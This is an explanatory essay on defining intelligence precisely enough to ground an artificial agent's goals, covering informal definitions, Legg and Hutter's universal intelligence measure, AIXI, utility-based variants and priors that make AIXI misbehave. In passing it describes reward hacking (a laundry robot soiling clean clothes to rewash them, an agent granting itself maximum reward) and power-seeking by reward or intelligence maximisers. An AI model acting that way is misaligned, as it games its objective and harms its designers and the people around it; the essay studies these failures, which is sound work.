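# Defining intelligent behaviour precisely enough to ground an artificial agent's goals

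## What the definition is for and what it must satisfy

An artificial agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, which somebody has to specify. Designers usually take the goal from people, by writing down a task, listing the values the agent should respect, or training the agent on people's judgements of its conduct. A smaller group of proposals takes the goal from intelligence itself. Under these proposals, the agent should become more intelligent, do what a fully rational agent would do in its place, or find the intelligent agents around it and work for whatever they want. All of these proposals depend on a definition of intelligent or rational behaviour, which psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have been trying to write for at least a century.

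A designer who trusts no list of human values may want to ground an agent's goals in intelligence instead. People disagree about morality, any list leaves things out, and a powerful machine might follow a bad list to the letter. Intelligence looks more neutral. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, took roughly this position in 1997. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay he wrote later, reconstructs his reasoning. He thought that people still argue about whether life has a meaning because the question is probably too hard for them, so they should build a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human) to answer it. If life turned out to have no meaning, no action was better than any other, and the builders had lost nothing. Since he thought this argument dealt with that case, he saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously. In the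 essay he calls this the mistake, because vague concepts will do while one is looking for better ones, but nobody should build a superintelligence on them.

The idea still has adherents. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, expects human intelligence to shrink to less than one per cent of the total and doubts that people could then remain in charge. In an interview reported by Gizmodo, Musk said that people can make sure AI has values that lead it to spread intelligence through the universe. Intelligence here serves as a value anchor, meaning that a designer uses it to define an agent's goals and anyone can later use it to check them. How well this works depends on how well intelligence is defined.

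### Agents, policies and rewards

Most of the candidate definitions use a model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. An agent acts on an environment, and the environment returns an observation. After *t* rounds the agent has a history of actions and observations, *a*₁*o*₁*a*₂*o*₂…*a*ₜ*o*ₜ. Its policy is the rule that maps each history to the next action. Two agents with the same policy behave alike in every situation, whatever their internal workings, so defining intelligent behaviour amounts to defining which policies are intelligent.

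A goal can be defined by rewards or by a utility function. A reward is a number that the environment sends the agent with each observation, and the agent does well if its rewards add up to a large total. A utility function scores outcomes or whole histories directly. For example, a cleaning robot might receive a reward of one point whenever its sensor registers a clean floor, while a utility function could score how clean the floor really is. If something covers the sensor, the rewards no longer depend on how clean the floor is, but the utility still does.

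Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) point out in *Open Ended Intelligence* that some states of an environment are more favourable than others relative to a goal the agent already has, but the environment does not itself send rewards. Every reward signal therefore depends on an earlier decision about what counts as success.

### Three uses of a definition

The most direct use of the definition is to make intelligence the quantity that the agent maximises. The philosopher Nick Land, whose work Jessica Taylor discusses in *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, calls this "intelligence optimization" and treats more intelligence as better than less. For this use, the definition must give agents a score that makes sense even for kinds of agent that nobody has yet seen, because a maximiser will try to become one of them.

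A designer might instead tell the machine to act as an intelligent agent would in its position. Yudkowsky early on held a loose version of this view. He assumed that any mind that worked out what it should do would be bound by its conclusion, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would find the right course and take it. For this purpose, the definition doesn't need to provide a score, but it must specify an action for each history without being given a goal in advance.

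An agent can take on human values without being given a list of them if it identifies other intelligent agents and adopts their goals. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a protocol for this called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. According to the overview *PreDCA*, the machine looks for programs running in the world that behave like agents, then picks out its own precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented its existence by acting differently. It narrows these down to its likely user, who should be causally close to it and about as capable as a human being, infers that user's utility function, and maximises it. The definition of intelligent behaviour must therefore separate agents from everything else and also determine what each agent wants. An error at either step would leave the machine pursuing the wrong party's goals, or goals it wrongly attributes to the right party.

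### The informal definitions and their circle

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered 71 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Cyril Burt described it as a quality that was "intellectual and not emotional or moral", while Howard Gardner included the ability to solve problems or create products that some culture values. Robert Sternberg described it as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain". Despite these differences, Legg and Hutter found recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an agent interacting with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some objective, and it depends on how well the agent adapts when objectives and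 environments change. They condensed these features into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

Nine of the eighteen definitions by AI researchers use the word "goal", and a tenth, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, refers to "the ends of the system". Several others imply a goal through an adjective or a verb. Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" needs someone to set the problems, and Roger Schank's "getting better over time" leaves open what the agent is getting better at. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, describes a rational agent as one that does the right thing, but in the textbook the designer supplies a performance measure that determines what is right.

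This circularity is a serious problem for a designer who distrusts lists of values and looks to intelligence to decide what an agent should pursue. If intelligence is defined as success in what the agent pursues, the designer still doesn't know what that should be. Here, a definition is circular when it already uses the notion of goal, right action or rationality that it was meant to supply.

Writing a particular goal into the definition breaks the circle, but the designer has then chosen a value and called it intelligence. Such definitions also misjudge agents that pursue other goals. Taylor imagines a critic who says that a machine filling the world with paperclips cannot be very clever because it makes so few staples. Defining intelligence as maximising observable reward has the same problem, because that is also a fixed goal and an agent can be highly effective at pursuing a different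 one.

Why not include every goal at once? Weinbaum and Veitas consider a "universal goal" and call it an absurdity, since any sequence of actions that serves some of the goals in it will damage others. A two-line calculation makes the point. Take any utility function *U* with values between 0 and 1, and pair it with its opposite, 1 − *U*. An agent that weights the two equally gives every outcome the value

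½*U* + ½(1 − *U*) = ½,

and has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Unequal weights would break the tie, but choosing the weights amounts to choosing the goal.

Competence is different, and one can coherently average it over many goals by giving an agent one goal after another, recording how well it does with each, and taking the mean. Universal intelligence, the formal measure that Legg and Hutter built on their summary sentence, works roughly this way. The mean measures how capable the agent is, but it does not answer the designer's question of what the agent should do once the examiner stops giving it goals.

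Some definitions try to leave goals out. Hideyuki Nakashima, in Legg and Hutter's collection, defines intelligence as the ability to process information "properly", where the system acquires its criteria of properness during the processing. If any criteria will do, every system is proper by its own criteria; if some are better than others, the definition lacks a standard for ranking them. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, drops reward and environment and defines an intelligent system as one that, given examples of a concept, generates further examples. It counts as intelligent to within a tolerance ε if no test in a chosen family can distinguish its products from the originals by a margin larger than ε. The definition is exact once someone has fixed the concept and the tests, and Ng leaves that to a kind of natural selection in which concepts that satisfy human needs spread.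 If the concept is "behaviour that achieves the goal", the definition depends on a goal again. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures the computational capacity that makes goal-achievement possible, without requiring anyone to name a goal. This avoids the circularity but gives the designer no goal to direct that capacity toward.

### No agreed definition

When two dozen prominent psychologists were asked to define intelligence in 1986, they all gave somewhat different answers (Chollet, 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence*). Recent reviews report no convergence since. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) examines six candidates (IQ scores, complex problem-solving, reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction) and finds that none is widely accepted. The highest support Chen reports is from a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers,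 in which 56 per cent endorsed Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, has no agreed definition either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts and attributes much of the dispute over when it will arrive to this variety. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that many definitions come from the companies that build the systems, and that a company's definition tends to include the features of its best model.

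Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows that the choice of definition can change the conclusion drawn from the same evidence. The paper examines the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under definitions based on levels of capability, psychometric profiles or the efficiency of learning new skills. Under an economic definition, the question stayed open for lack of data on how far machines replace workers, and a sixth position gives no yes-or-no answer. More evidence about the systems would not resolve the disagreement, because the definitions measure different quantities.

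*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a thick concept, meaning that calling behaviour intelligent both describes it and expresses approval, so people with different values will define intelligence differently. If this is right, a designer who turns to intelligence to avoid disputes about value will still face one. Legg and Hutter are more hopeful, and think that many of the definitions say the same thing in different words. They may be right, but the definitions share the idea of success relative to a goal, so even an agreed definition would presuppose a goal and could not ground the agent's goals without circularity.

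### Measuring progress and supplying goals

A researcher who only wants to track progress can tolerate a good deal of this vagueness. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues this using the example of the self-driving car. Nobody settled whether the term covered a car following a buried cable, or the 1995 vehicle that crossed the United States under its own control for 98.2 per cent of the way. Engineers still made progress, because they could count accidents and measure how far a car went without help.

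A measure of intelligence also does not have to cover a system's goals. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal co-authored by Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing an AI system on unpublished tasks for each faculty and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile shows what share of the sample the system beats on each faculty. The paper excludes the system's propensities, such as its willingness to take risks or its alignment with human values, as beyond its scope. This exclusion is sensible for a measuring instrument, but it means that two systems could both reach the 99th percentile on all ten faculties and still act in opposite ways.

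If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* gives a reason to expect this. Minds that predict well come to make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against, but those that are good at steering the world can steer it toward quite different outcomes.

An imperfect definition can also do far more harm in an agent's objective than in a measure. Chen judges definitions by a method of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who called the replacement of a vague everyday concept by an exact one "explication". An explication should resemble the old concept, be exact, prove fruitful for science, and be simple, and Carnap thought it more or less satisfactory rather than true or false. The resemblance may be loose. Zoologists, for example, improved their science by replacing the everyday "fish" with a concept that excludes whales. In a measure, odd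 cases at the edge of the definition produce a few surprising scores, but an agent that searches for the highest score will seek out those cases if they score higher, including ones where the definition departs from the designer's intention.

### Six tests

A definition meant to supply an agent's goals must therefore meet stricter conditions than one used only for measurement. Six of these conditions are enough to judge the candidates.

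1. It contains no hidden goal. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work", and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report the objection that this ranks other work lower. For OpenAI that may be a reasonable choice, but it is a choice of values, and a designer could not learn from it what is worth doing.

2. It gives one answer in every case. Chen's example is the marshmallow experiment, in which children who wait get more sweets. If intelligence is reward and the examiner counts sweets minute by minute, the greedy child comes out ahead. If the examiner counts at the end, the patient child does, though nobody can then tell foresight from luck.

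3. It does not depend on arbitrary conventions. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) already asks that a definition not be tied to particular senses, environments or goals. "Human-level" fails this test: *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no standard human being, no standard set of tasks and no standard allowance of time and tools. Complete generality is no way out. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites the "No Free Lunch" theorem, on which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem. Somebody has to decide which problems count for more, and the decision needs a reason behind it.

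4. It applies to agents with limited resources. Every real machine runs out of time and memory, and a definition that only an infinitely fast computer could satisfy would give such a machine no instruction it could follow. MIRI's working definition takes a step in this direction by dividing an agent's power to achieve its preferences by the resources it uses, so that of two equally successful agents the thriftier is the more intelligent.

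5. No trick satisfies it. Chen describes a laundry robot, rewarded for washing dirty clothes, that soils clean ones in order to wash them again. Recognising other agents' goals invites a trick of its own. A table is extremely good at being exactly the table it is, so with a sufficiently contrived utility function one could call it a brilliant agent, and Kosoy's protocol penalises complicated utility functions for this reason. Memorised answers are a harder case. Ng accepts a system that has merely stored them as intelligent, and others would call that cheating.

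6. An agent that takes it as a goal behaves acceptably. This goes further than the ban on tricks. The laundry robot exploits a gap between the wording and the intention, whereas an agent told to maximise its intelligence might do precisely that, with no misunderstanding, and take everything its neighbours need in order to do it.

The last test requires a judgement about what is acceptable, which the designer hoped to avoid. But it requires less than a list of values, because people who could never agree on a complete account of the good can still agree to reject a machine that starves them.

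The tests also conflict with one another. In a footnote, MIRI suggests that its working definition could be made precise by fixing a standard range of preferences and environments and weighting them by human concerns, so that an AI's ability to do science would count for more than its ability to paint abstract art. Fixing the weights would bring the definition much closer to giving one answer in every case, but it would also make human priorities part of the meaning of intelligence.

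## Scoring success across many environments

In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) turned the informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into an equation that gives every policy a single number. *Universal Intelligence* presents the same measure at greater length. To write the equation, they first had to define success in one environment, then decide how to add up success over infinitely many.

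### Success in one environment

Legg and Hutter use rewards to teach an agent its goal, as animal trainers do. Building the goal into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining the goal in words would only work for agents that understand language. Each observation therefore comes with a reward, and the history becomes *a*₁*o*₁*r*₁*a*₂*o*₂*r*₂…, where each reward *r* is a number between 0 and 1. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. The policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in the same way.

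*Universal Intelligence* illustrates the loop with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins the coins if the guess is correct. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, because that comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

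The agent should collect as much reward as possible, but which agent does best can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but from round 641 onwards the second is ahead. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward *i* rounds away by γ to the power *i*. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts as about 0.42 at ten rounds away and about 0.004 at a hundred, so the agent plans roughly twenty rounds ahead. Whatever the value of γ, some tasks need a longer horizon, and each value would give a different definition of intelligence.

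Legg and Hutter avoid the choice by admitting only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. The value of a policy in an environment is then its expected total reward:

*V*(π, μ) = **E**[*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ + …] ≤ 1

The coin game qualifies if the prize for a correct guess starts at ½ and halves each round. Always guessing one head then has a value of ½, always guessing no heads ¼, and guessing at random ⅓. The preference between early and late rewards is now part of the environment, so whoever writes the environment chooses it.

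### Which environments count, and for how much

If somebody changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would be useless until engineers reworked it. A measure of general intelligence should reflect this difference, so Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, because a short program can calculate the probabilities of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. The set excludes environments that have no finite description, but no known physical system is among them.

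These environments must have unequal weights, because equal weights on an infinite list cannot add up to a finite total above zero. Unequal weighting is also how the measure avoids the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a result about problems that all count the same. Legg and Hutter justify their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. A candidate asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent in an unknown environment has to make the same kind of guess.

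A good guess can still turn out badly. In another example from *Universal Intelligence*, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each one. Every "Yes" wins the note and every "No" loses it, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player is saying "Yes". Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say "No" and survive, and so could outscore the sensible player in this environment. The measure therefore has to reward sound guessing on average, over many environments.

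Simplicity also needs a measure, and Legg and Hutter use Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object on a given machine:

*K*(*x*) = min { length(*p*) : *U*(*p*) = *x* }

Here *p* is a program and *U* is the reference machine, a universal computer. The choice of *U* can change how agents rank. The complexity of an environment, *K*(μ), is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. By the same measure, a string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Complexity is different from difficulty, since even a very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

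A bit has two possible values, so each extra bit of program length halves the weight, and an environment of complexity *K*(μ) has the weight 2^(−*K*(μ)). The universal intelligence of a policy, written Υ (a capital upsilon), is its value in each environment multiplied by that environment's weight, added up over the set *E* of all computable environments with bounded reward:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) · *V*(π, μ), summed over every μ in *E*

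The weights add up to no more than 1 because no program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. Every policy therefore scores between 0 and 1.

### A specialist and a generalist

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist agent scores 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the other two. A generalist scores 0.6 in all three.

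| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.25** | **about 0.244** |

The specialist wins narrowly, although an unweighted mean would put the generalist far ahead, at 0.6 against 0.33. The specialist wins because its one environment, A, is simple. If it had mastered C instead, it would have scored about 0.031. Even an agent that was perfect in both B and C but useless in A would score only 0.156.

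In the full sum, too, an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. Because the weights have a finite total, some finite list of environments determines every agent's score to within a millionth.

Deep Blue scores poorly because its one strength is in an environment that takes a fairly long program to describe, and it fails in almost all the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. The learner takes the action with the highest average nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise. It ranks higher because it finds some pattern to exploit in almost every environment.

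*Universal Intelligence* then improves this learner in stages. One environment rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The crude learner cannot exploit this because it keeps no record of its last action, but a version with a longer memory can. Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round *k* gives a reward of 2^(−*k*−4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding down in the next round gives sixteen times the reward for resting in that round. An agent that looks only one reward ahead mostly stays at the bottom, and if it always rests it collects 1/16 in total. One that looks two rewards ahead and climbs whenever it can collects 1/3. In both environments the more flexible agent scores higher, as one would hope. The ranking of more complicated agents is usually hard to prove, and Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank. Much of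 the human brain is specialised for the human senses, so people might not score far above some learning algorithms.

The score depends only on the policy, so a huge table of precomputed answers would score the same as an ingenious program that behaved the same way. *Universal Intelligence* accepts this, arguing that what matters in a machine is how well it works.

### AIXI, the highest-scoring policy

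If we read 2^(−*K*(μ)) as the probability that the agent is in environment μ, then Υ(π) is the total reward that the policy π can expect. The highest-scoring policy therefore always takes the action with the greatest expected future reward under those probabilities. Hutter had already defined this agent and named it AIXI. *Universal Intelligence* explains that the measure was developed from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI ranks first by construction, so its rank is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

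Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI, for an agent that lives for *m* rounds, in one line. In round *k* it takes the action

*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The last sum covers every program *q* that would produce both the history so far and the future under consideration, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of *q*. The bracket contains the rewards still to come. Each "max" picks the best action for one round, and the Σ paired with it averages over what the environment might send back. The two operations alternate until the end of the agent's life.

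Suppose AIXI's only hypotheses were the three environments in the table, all deterministic. It would start by giving A, B and C probabilities of about 62, 31 and 8 per cent, in proportion to their weights. If A could not have produced the first observation, it would drop out, leaving B at 80 per cent and C at 20. AIXI would then calculate the reward every possible plan would bring under B and under C, take the first step of the best plan, and repeat the process after the next observation. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because it experiments whenever it expects the information to bring more reward later than the experiment gives up. AIXI may do worse than a specialist in a particular environment, where it still has to learn what the specialist's designers already knew, but no agent can beat its weighted average reward across all the environments.

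No computer can calculate the measure or run AIXI. Finding the Kolmogorov complexity of a string would require running every program shorter than the best one known to see whether any of them prints it. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which. One can keep finding shorter programs but cannot, in general, know that the latest is the shortest. Calculating Υ requires the Kolmogorov complexity of infinitely many environments, and AIXI requires the weight of every program that fits its history. Hutter describes AIXI as "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but with no sign of when they have done so. Even if the weights were available, searching all possible futures would take impractically long.

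*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition that is unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. An examiner could estimate it by testing the agent in a finite sample of environments, each a randomly generated program. Hutter reports that one approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

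### Where the goal enters

The formula has no term for the agent's goal, because the goal is part of each environment. Two environments can obey the same laws but reward opposite things, and the measure counts them as separate tests of how well a policy pursues what each one rewards. The agent never has to pursue opposite goals at once, since the rewards in its history show which goal applies.

A designer therefore cannot use Υ to decide which goal an agent should have. AIXI specifies an action for every history, as a definition of right action should, but only because somebody has already decided what to reward. If the reward signal stayed at zero forever, AIXI would still act, but with little that could be called a purpose. It would choose actions based on hypotheses in which rewards begin later, giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

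Legg and Hutter acknowledge that having the environment send rewards is artificial. The universe sends no rewards, they write, so the most accurate model would have a separate goal system that observed the environment and rewarded the agent. For convenience, they make this system part of the environment. They do not put it inside the agent, because the agent could then grant itself the maximum reward.

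The measure also misjudges capable agents that pursue something other than reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) points out that scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, because replacing every reward *r* by 1 − *r* turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies the lowest-scoring agent as "AIXI's twin sister", which predicts and plans exactly as AIXI does but seeks the least reward instead of the most. Most people would call the two agents equally clever, but AIXI gets the highest score and its twin gets the lowest.

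*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends the measure to negative rewards, or punishments, and argues that an agent which extracts large punishments on average has negative intelligence. The paper also considers taking the absolute value of the score, which would rate such an agent level with a counterpart that extracts equally large rewards. An agent that ignores rewards would still score 0 on reference machines with a suitable symmetry, because its score in each environment is cancelled by its score in the same environment with rewards and punishments swapped. A machine that skilfully pursued its own aim while ignoring reward would therefore receive the same score as one that repeated a single action forever.

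### Utility functions in place of reward

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's reward signal with a utility function *u*, supplied by the designer, which assigns a number to each whole history of actions and observations. The agent keeps AIXI's beliefs about its environment but chooses the policy with the highest expected *u*. Each admissible utility function has its own ideal agent, and AIXI is one of these agents. One motive for the change is safety, since a pure reward maximiser would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give it.

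An admissible utility function must be continuous, meaning that as a history unfolds, the best and worst final scores still possible converge to a single value. Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Without it, there may be no best policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it in round *t* gives a reward of 1 − 1/*t*. Waiting one more round always gives slightly more, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is best.

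A further difficulty is that some of the agent's hypotheses are programs that stop producing output, so they predict a history only up to a certain point. No algorithm can weed all of them out. With rewards, the usual practice is to treat the break as death and count only the rewards received before it. With a general utility function, someone has to decide what value to give a history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to treat the break as ignorance, meaning that the hypothesis makes no prediction about what follows. They explore a cautious rule that assumes the worst possible continuation.

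Whether a stop is interpreted as death or ignorance can reverse the agent's decision. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of stopping the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward in round *t* is multiplied by 2^(−*t*). Always taking action 1 therefore has a value of 1. If a stop means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3, so action 1 is better. If a stop means ignorance, the worst continuation still gives 1 per round, because the environment has no smaller reward. Always taking action 2 then has a value of 4/3, so action 2 is better. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they leave open whether a better rule exists.

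The designer must now choose *u* and also either decide how much an interrupted history is worth or adopt a rule for handling ignorance. The utility function applies to histories and not directly to the world, so it can distinguish a clean floor from a covered sensor only if the agent's actions and observations differ in the two cases. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one continuous utility function to another, so the choice of goal remains open, as it was before the generalisation.

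### The endpoint of machine intelligence

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses universal intelligence to describe how far AI could go. Legg, Hutter and Wyeth are among its fourteen authors. The report treats intelligence as a continuum with three landmarks. AGI is a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years to work on a single problem with 2010 technology. AIXI, at the far end, has the highest possible score. No computable system can reach AIXI, but increasingly powerful ones could approximate it.

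Genewein and colleagues use the measure to show what happens as the set of tasks used to assess intelligence grows. They say they do not use it literally, and they do not try to calculate any system's score. On a narrow benchmark, a large neural network may well beat AIXI. As the benchmark broadens towards all computable tasks, AIXI is bound to win eventually, provided it has received the same training data. Genewein and colleagues also think of progress in AI as a rise in this hypothetical score, but they note that two systems with similar scores may be good at very different things.

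Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that averaging over all computable worlds may be the wrong way to guide systems meant for this one. They suggest that one could include only tasks that interest people now or will in the future. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also mention the option of just giving the tasks of interest more weight. Either way, people would have to say which tasks interest them, and the measure would lose some of the neutrality that made it attractive as a foundation.

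The report separately discusses what goals an ASI might pursue, comparing rewards set from outside with internal aims such as seeking knowledge. It leaves which goals an ASI should have to the literature on AI safety and alignment. A system's position on the scale therefore doesn't determine its goals, even at the highest level a computable system can reach.

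## Choosing how much each environment counts

Universal intelligence weights an environment by the length of the shortest program that computes it, which depends on the programming language. Shane Legg and Joel Veness illustrate this with Lisp and Prolog in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A reference machine that resembled Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly in terms of lists, while one that resembled Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. The formula works equally well with either machine, so whoever applies it has to choose.

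The choice of machine can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, environments A, B and C had complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the specialist beat the generalist by 0.25 to about 0.244. If A takes 3 bits and B takes 2 on another machine, the specialist's score falls to 0.125, because it succeeds only in A. The generalist scores 0.6 in every environment and the three weights have the same total as before, so it stays at about 0.244 and now leads by almost two to one.

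### How far two machines can disagree

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a more extreme case. On an ordinary machine, a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits. But a rigged machine could be built to print this record whenever its program is the single digit 0. If the program starts with a 1, the rigged machine drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It can compute everything the ordinary machine can, so it is just as universal, but on it the record has a complexity of one bit.

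There is a limit to such disagreements. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads a translator, and the translator has a fixed length of *c* bits, whatever program comes after it. For any object *x*, therefore,

*K*₁(*x*) ≤ *K*₂(*x*) + *c*

where *K*₁ and *K*₂ are its complexities on the two machines. This is the invariance theorem. In Müller's example the rigged machine needs a translator of one bit to run the ordinary machine's programs, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one, because the translator has to contain the record.

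For prediction, a fixed constant is usually tolerable. In Solomonoff induction, the standard theory of prediction with such weights, the number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence of digits is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine raises this limit by a fixed number, even for an infinite sequence. But the constant can be large. If the two machines' program lengths differ by at most *c* bits, *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that switching machines can multiply an environment's weight by up to 4^*c*, which is about a million when *c* is 10. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), theorists deal with this by proving only results that hold on every universal machine.

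An agent is in a worse position than a predictor because it sees only the consequences of what it does. A predictor sees the next digit whether or not it guessed correctly, so every mistake counts against the hypotheses behind it. But if an agent's initial weights imply that opening a certain door leads to disaster, it will leave the door shut and never find out whether it does. AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises expected reward under these weights, learns to predict the rewards of its own course of action but may never learn what the alternatives would have brought.

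### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove that AIXI can have no invariance theorem. Their proofs use the fact that a universal prior is any weighting that gives every computable environment a positive weight, however small. If one computable environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight and all environments share the remaining 0.1 per cent in their old proportions, the result is another universal prior. Leike and Hutter treat choosing this prior as choosing a different machine.

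Suppose the favoured environment offers two actions at the start. One leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and the other to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter discount future rewards and rescale the total to lie between 0 and 1. A policy scores more than 0.999 if it starts with the right action and less than 0.001 if it starts with the wrong one. Skill in all the other environments changes the score by less than 0.001. Anyone who wants AIXI to fail can find out which action it takes first on the original machine and make that action lead to hell.

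The *dogmatic prior* changes the agent's beliefs instead of the test. Choose any computable policy π, sensible or not, and a small number ε. Then define an environment that behaves exactly like the original weighted mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation. Give this threatening environment a weight of ½ and the original mixture a weight of ε/2. While the agent obeys, both predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change their relative weights. If it deviates, its expected reward is at most

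1/(1 + ε) · 0 + ε/(1 + ε) · 1 < ε

because even the mixture cannot give more than 1. Obeying is therefore the only best action whenever the original mixture predicts a future reward above ε for following π. With ε at 0.01, the agent holds the threat to be about 99 per cent likely, and it will put up with any policy that promises more than a hundredth of the maximum.

For example, suppose AIXI gets a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. Under a prior that is dogmatic about π, AIXI also gets only a third right, whereas tossing a coin would get half right. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the next reward is immune, because a threat about the future cannot deter it.

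Two corollaries concern universal intelligence. A computable policy can score almost as low as possible by memorising what the worst possible agent would do until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. If AIXI's prior is dogmatic about such a policy, with ε small enough, AIXI copies it during those rounds. AIXI then scores close to the minimum on the original measure, although it plans perfectly by its own beliefs. If the measure is instead defined by weights that are dogmatic about a policy π, AIXI with those weights has the highest score by definition. Because AIXI behaves almost exactly like π, π must score almost as high. π can be any computable policy, including one that always does nothing.

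This is a serious problem for a designer who tells a machine to act as the most intelligent agent would in its place. The instruction is exact for any given weights, but it can mean doing nothing under one set and following a rule that somebody picked beforehand under another. Telling the machine to raise its own score is no safer, because under the heaven-and-hell weights it would need to get only one action right and could neglect everything else.

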